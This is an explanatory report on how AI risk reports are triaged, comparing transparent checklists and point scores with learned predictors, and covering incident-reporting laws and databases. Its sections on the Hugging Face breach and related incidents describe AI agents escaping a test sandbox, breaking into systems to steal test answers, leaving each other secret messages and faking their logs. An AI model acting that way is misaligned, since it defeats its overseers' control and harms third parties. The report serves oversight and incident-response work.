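# Transparent scoring rules and learned predictors for triaging AI risk reports

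## What happens to a report about an AI risk

Triage is the sorting of cases when there are too many to handle, as hospitals do with patients and software firms do with bugs. In AI safety, the cases are reports of harms, near misses or hazards involving AI systems, and they can come from any source. Users and researchers send reports to AI companies, companies send them to regulators, and public databases accept them from almost anyone. None of these organizations can investigate every report, so they need a way to decide which ones a person will open first and, in practice, which will go unopened.

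Reports can be triaged with a published rule, such as a checklist or point score, that anyone can recompute by hand, or with a statistical model trained on past cases. A language model that rates reports against a written scale falls somewhere between the two. Researchers have done little to test any of these methods on AI risk reports, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, psychology and software security, and it is unclear how much of it applies to AI.

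### An AI company's safety team

Many of the reports that reach a company's safety team are flags raised by its own software. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists scan activity on ChatGPT and flag what looks dangerous. A trained reviewer reads the conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case up for closer review. A small share of cases goes on to an in-depth investigation, where staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

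In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account for violent content, a human reviewed it, and OpenAI banned the user without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral to police. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the user's name became public in February 2026. By then the user had allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

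What happened inside the company is in dispute. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people present at the shooting in the town's school filed thirty complaints in September, after seven victims' families sued in April. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended alerting the police, but the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI says that public relations played no part. Both sides agree that a person saw the flag, so detection worked. They disagree about how high a priority the case should have had after that. O'Leary wrote that under the company's revised criteria it would refer the same account today.

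The form matters for reports that come from outside. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had 7 fields, and the longest, at the security catalogue MITRE ATLAS, had 53. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the location, yet most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. A longer form would speed up triage but put people off filing. A usable tip can help a lot if somebody reads it at once. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. The access path had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, according to The Next Web's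 *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### A regulator

Regulators depend heavily on what companies choose to send them, and so far the visible failures have come before triage starts. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after one of OpenAI's agents (a model that acts on its own with software tools) breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Ranking cannot help a report that arrives among ordinary correspondence. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office received OpenAI's account of how its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

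In the United States, the federal reporting channels are only weeks old. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026. A company that follows them preserves the evidence, keeps tamper-resistant logs, reconstructs what the agent did and analyses the root cause. The agencies also invite reports of near misses, which they define as events that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Collecting these reports is sensible for learning, but it will also increase the number that need triage.

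A late report can also do harm. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, so the police held the tip for at least two months without the company telling them that a model had sent it. New York is setting up an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) warn that the state's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting and that no standard exists for what an AI incident report should contain.

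### A public database

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of harms and near harms that AI systems have caused. Anyone can submit a report, and people review it before it goes in. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) gave the total as 6,173 reports over eight years as of 14 May 2026, or about four for each numbered incident. His slides credit one person, Daniel Atherton, as the editing team.

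One editor's time shapes what enters the AI Incident Database. The database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, another 109 by the end of April, and 148 between May and July, as Atherton (2026) recorded in *AI Incident Roundup*. By mid-November the newest entry was number 1828, about 210 numbers further on. Atherton warns against reading these figures as a rise in harm, because they partly reflect what he had time to research. After seeing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, he worked backwards through the local press and added a cluster of Kosovan incidents. The same batch included a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021, five years after it happened.

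Passing over a report does less damage here than in Tumbler Ridge, at least immediately. The harm is left out of the record that researchers and regulators consult. McGregor also calls the 6,173 reports "training examples", and a statistical model can't learn from a case that was never added.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has instead automated the work. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to extract entries from news articles. The monitor held about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 and about 19,660 on 5 December. The site gives only approximate totals, but they imply roughly 25 new entries a day, against fewer than two a day at the AI Incident Database between May and July. The two databases count different things. The monitor tracks press coverage, as the title of the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the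 media* (2026) indicates, so it misses any harm that no journalist covers.

### Why somebody has to choose

Companies handle much larger volumes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and received 398,000 appeals. Spending ten minutes on each appeal, which is hardly enough for an investigation, would take about 66,000 hours, or the full-time work of some 74 people for the half-year. Anthropic overturned 42,000 of those bans, so skipping the appeals would have left many mistakes in place. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company filed 126,597 child-safety reports in the same six months with NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. That added about 700 reports a day to NCMEC's queue.

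Serious cases can also be extremely rare. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for test runs in which its models had reached the open internet without permission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic reported that a first pass for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute would have needed about 85 working years to review the flagged ones. The search found four incidents, one of which dated from January and had gone unnoticed until August.

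There are four broad ways to decide what gets read. The oldest is case-by-case judgement, in which someone reads the report and decides, as OpenAI's reviewers do. A transparent rule fixes the questions in advance. It can be a checklist, whose yes/no answers determine whether to escalate, or a point score, which adds up whole-number points and compares the total with a cutoff. The questions, points and cutoff are public, so a reporter or an auditor can redo the sum. OpenAI's structured criteria do not qualify, because OpenAI's description of them does not include the criteria themselves. A learned predictor is a statistical model that outputs a probability or a ranking. Its weights are fitted to past reports and their labels, which are verdicts such as "serious" that somebody recorded. A model rater is a language model instructed to rate each report against a written scale. Anthropic's use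 of Claude on the 9.2 million transcripts comes close to that.

### How bad and how likely

Two entries on the OECD monitor were dated 5 December 2026. One was about a South Korean student who had cheated in school exams with a hidden camera and AI. The other was about a warning from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction. The monitor's labels show the type of harm and whether it has happened or might happen, but not its size or likelihood. Ranking the entries by how certain it is that the harm has happened would put the exam cheating first, while ranking them by severity would keep the extinction warning at the top permanently.

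Severity is how bad the harm would be if the report is right and nobody acts. Probability is how likely that is. A ranking needs both, and the simplest way to join them is to multiply:

expected harm = probability × severity

A report of a 1% chance of 1,000 units of harm has an expected harm of 10 units, so it goes ahead of a report of a 60% chance of 5 units, which has an expected harm of 3. In general, a 1% report outranks a 60% report whenever its harm is more than 60 times as large.

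Multiplying probability by severity works best for reports about particular systems and events, with severity scored in a few broad bands. Nobody can estimate the probability of a very rare catastrophe well, and if severity has no upper limit, a report with a guessed probability of one in a million can outrank every other report in the queue. Investigators also need something specific to investigate, and general warnings about extinction give them very little.

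OpenAI's threshold in June 2025, "credible and imminent", was in effect a test of probability. Every case of possible mass violence is severe, so the threshold covered only how likely the violence was and how soon it might happen. The company has since loosened the test, reasoning that a user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. A looser test identifies more real attackers, but it also leads to more police visits to people who were never going to hurt anyone.

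### One queue, worked through

The terms for comparing methods are easier to learn from an example. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 20 are serious, and can investigate 100. These figures and the success rates of the methods below are invented, and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

The base rate is the share of all incoming reports that are serious, here 2%. Capacity is the number the office can investigate, here 100 a month. Sensitivity is the share of the serious reports that a method selects, and precision is the share of the selected reports that are serious. (Security researchers call these coverage and efficiency, and doctors call precision the positive predictive value.)

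| Method | Serious reports found | Serious reports missed | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2 | 18 | 10% | 2% |
| Point score | 12 | 8 | 60% | 12% |
| Learned predictor | 15 | 5 | 75% | 15% |
| Perfect ranking | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20% |

Precision is low even for a good method, because the office opens 100 reports and there are only 20 serious ones to find. A perfect method would select 80 reports that aren't serious, and the predictor selects 85. For the same work, the point score finds six times as many serious reports as random choice, so precision alone is a misleading measure of whether these methods are worth investigators' time.

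Precision also falls with the base rate. If only 10 reports in the month were serious and the point score still caught 60% of them, it would find 6, and its precision would halve to 6%. Serious incidents were much rarer in Anthropic's transcripts. A reviewer that raised a false alarm on one harmless transcript in ten thousand would have flagged about 920 harmless transcripts along with the four real incidents.

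The office cannot measure the point score's sensitivity. To know that the score missed 8 serious reports, someone would have to know what was in the 900 that nobody opened.

Researchers often summarize a method's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen serious report above a randomly chosen non-serious one. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The example has 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of a serious and a non-serious report, and the AUROC is the share of these that the method ranks correctly.

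The AUROC is a limited guide to how many serious reports this office will find, because it also depends on the order of reports that nobody will open. The point score puts 12 serious and 88 non-serious reports in the top 100, leaving 8 serious and 892 non-serious reports below. Each of the 12 outranks each of the 892, so 10,704 pairs are certainly in the right order. Each of the 8 ranks below each of the 88, so 704 pairs are certainly in the wrong order. The other 8,192 pairs depend on the order within the top 100 and within the remaining 900, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.96 with the same 12 serious reports found. The predictor puts 15 serious reports in the top 100, and the same calculation gives a range from 0.68 to 0.98. The point score could therefore have an AUROC of 0.95 and still find fewer serious reports than the predictor with an AUROC of 0.70.

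Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. If a predictor gives 50 reports a 10% chance each of being serious, about 5 of them should turn out to be serious. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Calibration matters when the office multiplies probability by severity. In the earlier example, the two reports had expected harms of 10 and 3. If a predictor gives the first a probability of 0.1% instead of the true 1%, and correctly gives the second 60%, it still ranks them correctly by probability, so its AUROC doesn't fall. But the expected harms come out as 1 and 3, so the office opens the second report first, even though the first has the higher true expected harm.

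## How checklists and point scores are built and applied

The designer of a transparent rule has to choose how to combine the answers to its questions and how much weight to give each one. The rules with the longest record come from software security and medicine, and governments and standards bodies have started writing rules for AI.

### Checklists and decision trees

The simplest form is the all-or-nothing checklist. Its designer decides whether one yes is enough to escalate a report or every answer must be yes, and that decision has a large effect. Take the earlier queue of 1,000 reports, of which 20 are serious, and suppose the office asks three questions. Each question gets a yes for 80% of the serious reports and 10% of the others, and the answers are independent. These figures are also invented.

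| The office escalates a report if | Serious reports escalated | Non-serious reports escalated |
|---|---|---|
| any answer is yes | 20 | 266 |
| at least two answers are yes | 18 | 27 |
| all three answers are yes | 10 | 1 |

The office can investigate 100 reports. If a yes to any of the three questions is enough to trigger an investigation, the office gets nearly three times as many reports as it can handle. If all three answers must be yes, it misses half the serious reports and leaves most of its investigators idle. Counting the yes answers works much better than either rule, though answers are rarely independent in practice, so the real gain would be smaller.

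In a decision tree, each combination of answers leads to its own outcome. The best-known tree in security is SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) at Carnegie Mellon University proposed in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* as an alternative to numerical scores for software flaws. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses a version with four questions:

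- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw, has somebody only published a demonstration, or neither?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would it give them partial or total control of the software?
- Would the damage to the organization's mission and the public's well-being be low, medium or high?

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. CISA assigns each to one of four outcomes, from "Track" (patch on the normal schedule) to "Act" (involve the organization's leaders and fix the flaw as soon as possible).

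A tree needs no arithmetic, and an analyst who thinks an outcome is wrong can point to the exact line that produced it. A tree can also make the importance of one answer depend on another, which a plain sum can't. But every extra yes/no question doubles the number of lines to fill in. The tree also doesn't rank reports with the same outcome, so if 130 reports land in "Act" and the office can investigate 100, it doesn't help to choose among them. CISA's questions would also need rewriting for AI reports, because many of those involve no attacker, such as a report of a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

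### Point scores and where the weights come from

The "at least two" rule above is a point score in which every question is worth one point and the cutoff is two. Equal weights suit a designer who has no past cases to learn from, and psychologists have found that they often reduce accuracy only slightly, as long as each question is scored in the right direction.

A committee can also set the weights by judgement. The main example is CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), the standard severity score for software flaws. Version 3.1 has eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether a victim has to click on something. Each answer converts to a number, and a published formula, more complicated than a sum of points, combines the numbers into a score from 0 to 10. For version 4.0, released in 2023, FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains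 the standard, sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 classes and asked experts to compare the classes by severity. The result summarizes expert opinion about how bad a flaw is. It was not designed to predict which flaws attackers will use, and EPSS, a learned predictor, does that better.

If the office has labeled past reports, it can use them to estimate the weights. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called select-regress-round, in which the designer selects a few questions, fits a regression to past cases, scales the weights so that the largest equals a chosen whole number, and rounds them.

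Suppose an office has fitted its weights with a logistic regression, in which the weights add up to the logarithm of the odds that a report is serious. A yes to the question with the largest weight, 2.1, multiplies those odds by about 8. To make the largest weight 3, the office multiplies every weight by 3/2.1, or about 1.43, and rounds the results.

The office then scores two invented reports. In report A, a company's coding agent found a password in a configuration file and used it to log in to a server that was off limits. An engineer sent the logs and has since revoked the agent's access. In report B, a hospital chatbot told a nurse to give ten times the correct dose of a drug. The nurse noticed the error, gave the right dose and sent a screenshot. Nobody has fixed the chatbot. Other customers use both products.

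| Question | Weight | Scaled | Points | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system break limits its operator had set? | 2.1 | 3.00 | 3 | yes, 3 | no, 0 |
| Could the same failure happen elsewhere? | 1.3 | 1.86 | 2 | yes, 2 | yes, 2 |
| Did the reporter send logs or other evidence? | 0.6 | 0.86 | 1 | yes, 1 | yes, 1 |
| Has the operator contained the problem? | −0.4 | −0.57 | −1 | yes, −1 | no, 0 |
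| **Total** | | | | **5** | **3** |

With a cutoff of 4, the office investigates A and leaves B. Anyone with the table can check this and see that the result is odd. A tenfold overdose could have killed a patient, but none of the questions cover how bad the harm would have been.

Rounding the weights changes little here. The four answers can combine in 16 ways but produce only eight totals, from −1 to 6, so some reports that the regression would separate get the same score. No pair of reports reverses order. The probabilities also change little. If the regression's constant term is −5, report A has a 20% chance of being serious and report B a 4% chance. Converting the points back to probabilities gives 18% and 5%. Coarser rounding is riskier. If the largest weight becomes 1 instead of 3, the weights round to 1, 1, 0 and 0, so two of the four questions no longer affect the score.

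Ustun and Rudin (2019) avoid the rounding step. Their method, RiskSLIM, which they describe in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, searches directly among sets of small whole-number weights, for example from −5 to 5, for the set with the lowest value of

logistic loss + C₀ × (number of questions with a non-zero weight)

The logistic loss measures how far the score's probabilities were from what happened. For each past report, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the score gave to the true label, and RiskSLIM averages this over all the reports. If the score gave report A an 18% chance of being serious, the loss is 1.7 if A was serious and 0.2 if it was not. The constant C₀ is a penalty for each question, so RiskSLIM includes an extra question only if it lowers the average loss by more than C₀.

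The search is hard because the number of possible scores grows exponentially with the number of questions. Twenty questions with eleven possible weights each allow about 7 × 10²⁰. RiskSLIM approximates the curved loss from below with flat surfaces, solves that easier problem exactly, adds another surface where the approximation was poor, and repeats. When it stops, it also gives a bound on how much better any other score could be, which no rounding method provides. FasterRisk (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) is faster but lacks that guarantee. It finds many good sets of fractional weights and tries several scaling factors on each before rounding. Within minutes it produces a collection of scores from which an expert can pick one that makes sense.

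Struck and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM to create 2HELPS2B, a score doctors already use to estimate the chance that a hospital patient will have a seizure. It has six yes/no questions, mostly about the patient's brain-wave recording. Five carry one point and one carries two. A total of 0 means a risk below 5%, a total of 3 means 50%, and a total of 5 or more means 88%. The researchers had thousands of recordings with known outcomes. An office triaging AI reports has nothing similar, and both regression and direct optimization need labelled cases as much as a learned predictor does. The resulting rule is transparent, but any mistakes in the labels carry over into it.

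### Severity-by-likelihood matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with levels of severity along one side and levels of likelihood along the other, often five of each. The cell where a report falls sets its priority. Many organizations number the levels from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers, though the product isn't expected harm.

The levels are ordinal, meaning they are in order but the distances between them are unknown. Multiplying treats level 4 as twice level 2. Suppose each severity level is ten times worse than the one below it, so level 3 means 100 units of harm and level 5 means 10,000. Suppose also that likelihood level 2 means 5% and level 4 means 60%. A report with severity 5 and likelihood 2 scores 10 and has an expected harm of 500. A report with severity 3 and likelihood 4 scores 12 and has an expected harm of 60. The office would therefore start with the report that has about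 one-eighth of the expected harm. Adding the levels avoids this problem only if each step on both scales multiplies by the same factor.

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%, because very different risks share a cell. A matrix can also do worse than chance if more severe hazards tend to be less likely.

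A two-by-two matrix shows why. Suppose severity and likelihood both run from 0 to 1, each is split at 0.5, and every hazard's likelihood is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with severity and likelihood both at 0.375 falls in the lowest cell, although its risk (severity times likelihood) is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.65 and likelihood 0.10 gets a higher rating, although its risk is only 0.065. Every hazard in the lowest cell has a greater risk than every hazard outside it. Reports about AI plausibly follow this pattern, since the most catastrophic ones are mostly about unlikely events and the most common ones are mostly mild.

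### Scoring AI flaws, and disagreement between scorers

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws, has been adapting CVSS to AI agents under the name AIVSS (AI Vulnerability Scoring System). In version 0.5, a draft from 2025, the scorer starts with the flaw's CVSS score. The scorer then rates ten properties of the agent, such as its autonomy, its memory and its access to tools, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and adds the ratings to get a second score out of 10. AIVSS averages the two scores and multiplies the result by a factor between 0.91 and 1, which is highest if attackers are already using the flaw.

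Averaging can put a mild flaw ahead of a severe one. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 in an agent that scores 2 comes out at 5.7, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 4 in an agent that scores 8 comes out at 6.0, so the milder flaw in the more autonomous agent goes first. That might be the right order, but it depends on a point of autonomy being worth exactly as much as a point of severity, which is a matter of judgement. Spring and colleagues made a similar complaint about CVSS in 2018, arguing that FIRST had not justified its formula formally or empirically. Because AIVSS rates flaws in software, it would help with a report of a hijacked agent but not with most reports of harm to users.

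With a published formula, the same answers always give the same score, but people often give different answers. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score descriptions of common flaws. The participants disagreed on certain questions even for the top three types in a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, one of which was SQL injection (entering database commands into a form). When 59 of the participants later scored the same flaws again, 68% of them changed their severity ratings. Most participants knew that CVSS had such problems and still found it useful.

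One answer can change the priority. In CVSS 3.1, a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, with no login and total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, scores 9.8, which is "critical". If a second analyst decides that the victim has to click on something, the score drops to 8.8, which is "high". A company that patches critical flaws first would then give the flaw lower priority. The study covers software flaws, and its participants had a detailed specification. AI reports have no such shared specification, so disagreement about them could well be worse.

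### Laws as checklists

Laws on incident reporting are checklists, and a company must report an incident that meets any one criterion. The company therefore does the first round of triage, before any regulator sees the case. These laws are recent, and as of July 2025 only China and the European Union had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

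The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. A malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the Act leaves many of the list's terms undefined or vague. Two companies could therefore give different answers about the same event, as Wunder's participants did.

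The Act attaches two duties to this definition. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. They must report to national authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days after a death, or within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this partly as an early-warning system. The Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment that year postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It isn't clear whether the amendment also formally postponed the reporting duty, but the duty may have little practical effect until those obligations apply.

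The other duty, in Article 55, already applies. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on severity. New York's RAISE Act sets a single 72-hour deadline, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has a stricter checklist. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". A developer has 15 days from discovery to report one to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law also has a small triage rule, under which the office must review reports from developers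 but only "may" review those from the public.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Its agents used a flaw in the test environment to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and OpenAI revealed its part on 21 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

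Three weeks later, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers at a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. OpenAI had meanwhile notified the AI Office. Going through both checklists shows how the same event could get different answers.

| Item on the checklist | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| **California:** access to or theft of model weights that results in death or injury | No one hurt |
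| **California:** a catastrophe with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below |
| **California:** loss of control that causes death or injury | Control lost, no one hurt |
| **California:** a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |
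| **EU:** death or serious harm to health | No |
| **EU:** disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| **EU:** breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No public sign of one |
| **EU:** serious harm to property or the environment | No physical damage |
| **EU, in the Commission's guidelines:** a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model | Yes |

California's fourth item is the hardest to judge. Agents that fake their logs are deceiving their developer, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. The item would then apply only if the behaviour showed materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* argues that developers can't make this judgement with confidence. LawAI also noted that SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations,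 and that public data don't show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach was one of them.

The European answer was close too. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, point out that "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects, so the definition alone would probably not have covered the breach. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding. The Act may also not cover a model never put on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was internal. The case for applying the Act was stronger because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, had also taken part.

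### Near misses that score zero

Both laws count harm that has already happened, so a near miss usually gets a no on every line. The dosage error in report B would get a no on every line, and an episode that Hoefer described probably would too. A model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load, but the department processed none of them. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Bastians and Herbosch wrote that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office.

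There may be many more incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that company officials told the attorney general's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that every major AI lab had found the same problem. If the figure is right, a checklist that starts with death or injury would have passed almost none of these events to the regulator. A lack of reports could also mean that companies aren't complying. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

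To fix this, LawAI proposes listing events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, and making them reportable whether or not harm follows. Developers would also report near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) likewise recommends covering near misses, along with incidents during training and testing. A point score could do something similar by including a question about how bad the result would have been if nobody had stepped in, with a severe answer earning enough points to clear the cutoff alone.

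California's form would give staff little information for ranking the extra reports. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. LawAI wants the state to have the power to demand records and investigate, which would help with individual cases but add work to each one.

None of this is law yet. The Governor of California's 18 November announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends expanded incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. On 1 December, Governor Gavin Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for bills that had not yet passed, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised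 to put "full incident reporting" into law.

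## How a predictor is trained on past reports

A committee can write a point score without looking at past cases, but a learned predictor is limited by the quality of its training records. To build one, designers choose an outcome to predict, collect cases where that outcome is known, turn each case into variables, fit a model, calibrate it and set a cutoff. They repeat the process when the data change.

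The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to use a given software flaw, is a useful example of these steps. Its makers have published much of what they did, and their first version was close to a transparent rule.

### The outcome and the labels

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) described version 1, which predicted whether attackers would exploit a flaw within twelve months of its publication. Security teams found this impractical because they plan patching about a month ahead, so later versions predict exploitation in the next 30 days. The shorter window also means that every prediction can be checked within a month.

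The labels come from decoy computers and intrusion detectors that four organizations run around the world. When these sensors detect an attempted attack, they log the flaw and the date, and failed attempts count too. For version 3, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports 6.4 million records over six and a half years, covering 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws.

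The sensors recognize only attacks that somebody has written a signature for, and most sensors guard internet-facing networks, so an attack on a car's keyless entry would probably leave no record. The model can't tell whether a flaw with no recorded attacks was never attacked or was attacked without being detected. Partly for this reason, the researchers removed several common web flaws from the list of variables in 2019. Detectors usually catch attacks on those flaws as a class without logging the individual flaw, so the data would have made the flaws look safer than they are.

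### From a spreadsheet to 1,477 variables

For version 1, the researchers had 25,159 flaws, 921 of which attackers had exploited. They began with 3,587 candidate variables, such as the software's vendor, phrases in the flaw's description and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. They dropped every variable that never occurred with an exploited flaw, then any that occurred in fewer than 1% of flaws. Experts reviewed the rest and kept 53. A regression with a penalty on large weights cut the list to 16.

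The resulting formula fits in a spreadsheet. The researchers' own example is BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop.

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −6.18 |
| The vendor is Microsoft | +2.44 |
| An attack toolkit includes working code | +2.00 |
| Somebody has published demonstration code | +1.50 |
| The public record lists ten references: 1.01 × ln(10 + 1) | +2.42 |
| An attacker can run code of their choice | +0.57 |
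| An attacker can do it remotely | +0.23 |
| **Total** | **2.98** |

The total is the logarithm of the odds, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^−2.98), or 95%. Without the two kinds of published code, the total would be −0.52 and the probability 37%. Anyone could redo this sum, but re-estimating the weights would require exploitation records that belonged to companies that don't publish them.

Some of the weights are odd. A flaw in a Google product gets −0.89, which cuts its predicted odds of being exploited by more than half. The researchers attribute this to Google's active part in the public numbering of flaws, which means that many of its flaws get a number and attackers use very few of them. A predictor for AI reports could similarly penalize a conscientious company that reported every minor failure. The company's name would get a negative weight, so a serious report from it would start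 with a lower score than the same report from a more secretive competitor.

Version 2 moved the calculation to a central server, which made room for far more variables.

| Version | Daily scores from | Variables | Model | Accuracy, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | 16 | logistic regression | 0.30 |
| 2 | March 2022 | 1,164 | boosted trees | 0.43 |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 | boosted trees | 0.78 |

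The last column is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. Like the AUROC, it has a maximum of 1, but it suits rare outcomes better because ranking the many easy negatives low does little to raise it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to version 1, which was designed for a twelve-month outcome, and version 3 had training data that ended only a month before the test.

Boosting builds decision trees one after another. The first tree sorts the flaws into groups with different exploitation rates. Each later tree predicts the remaining errors, and the program adds a fraction of that prediction to the score. Version 3 was trained for 65 rounds, with trees up to 20 levels deep. Trees can capture how factors combine, for example when published code matters a lot for one kind of flaw and little for another. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, did slightly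 worse, at 0.74.

Version 3 is more accurate, but nobody can work out its scores by hand. A technique called SHAP can still split each score into contributions from the variables. The central server also scores only published flaws, whereas a company could enter a secret one in the earlier spreadsheet. AI companies and regulators would face that problem constantly, since many of the reports they handle are confidential.

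### Calibration, cutoffs and retraining

A predictor needs to be tested on cases outside its training data, preferably later ones, because it will be used to predict future events. The EPSS team trained the final version 3 on data up to October 2022 and tested it on exploitation in December, and its predictions were well calibrated.

The team also reported a Brier score of 0.016. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so zero is perfect. Low scores are easy to get when the outcome is rare. Attackers exploited only about 4% of flaws that month, so a model that predicted 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04.

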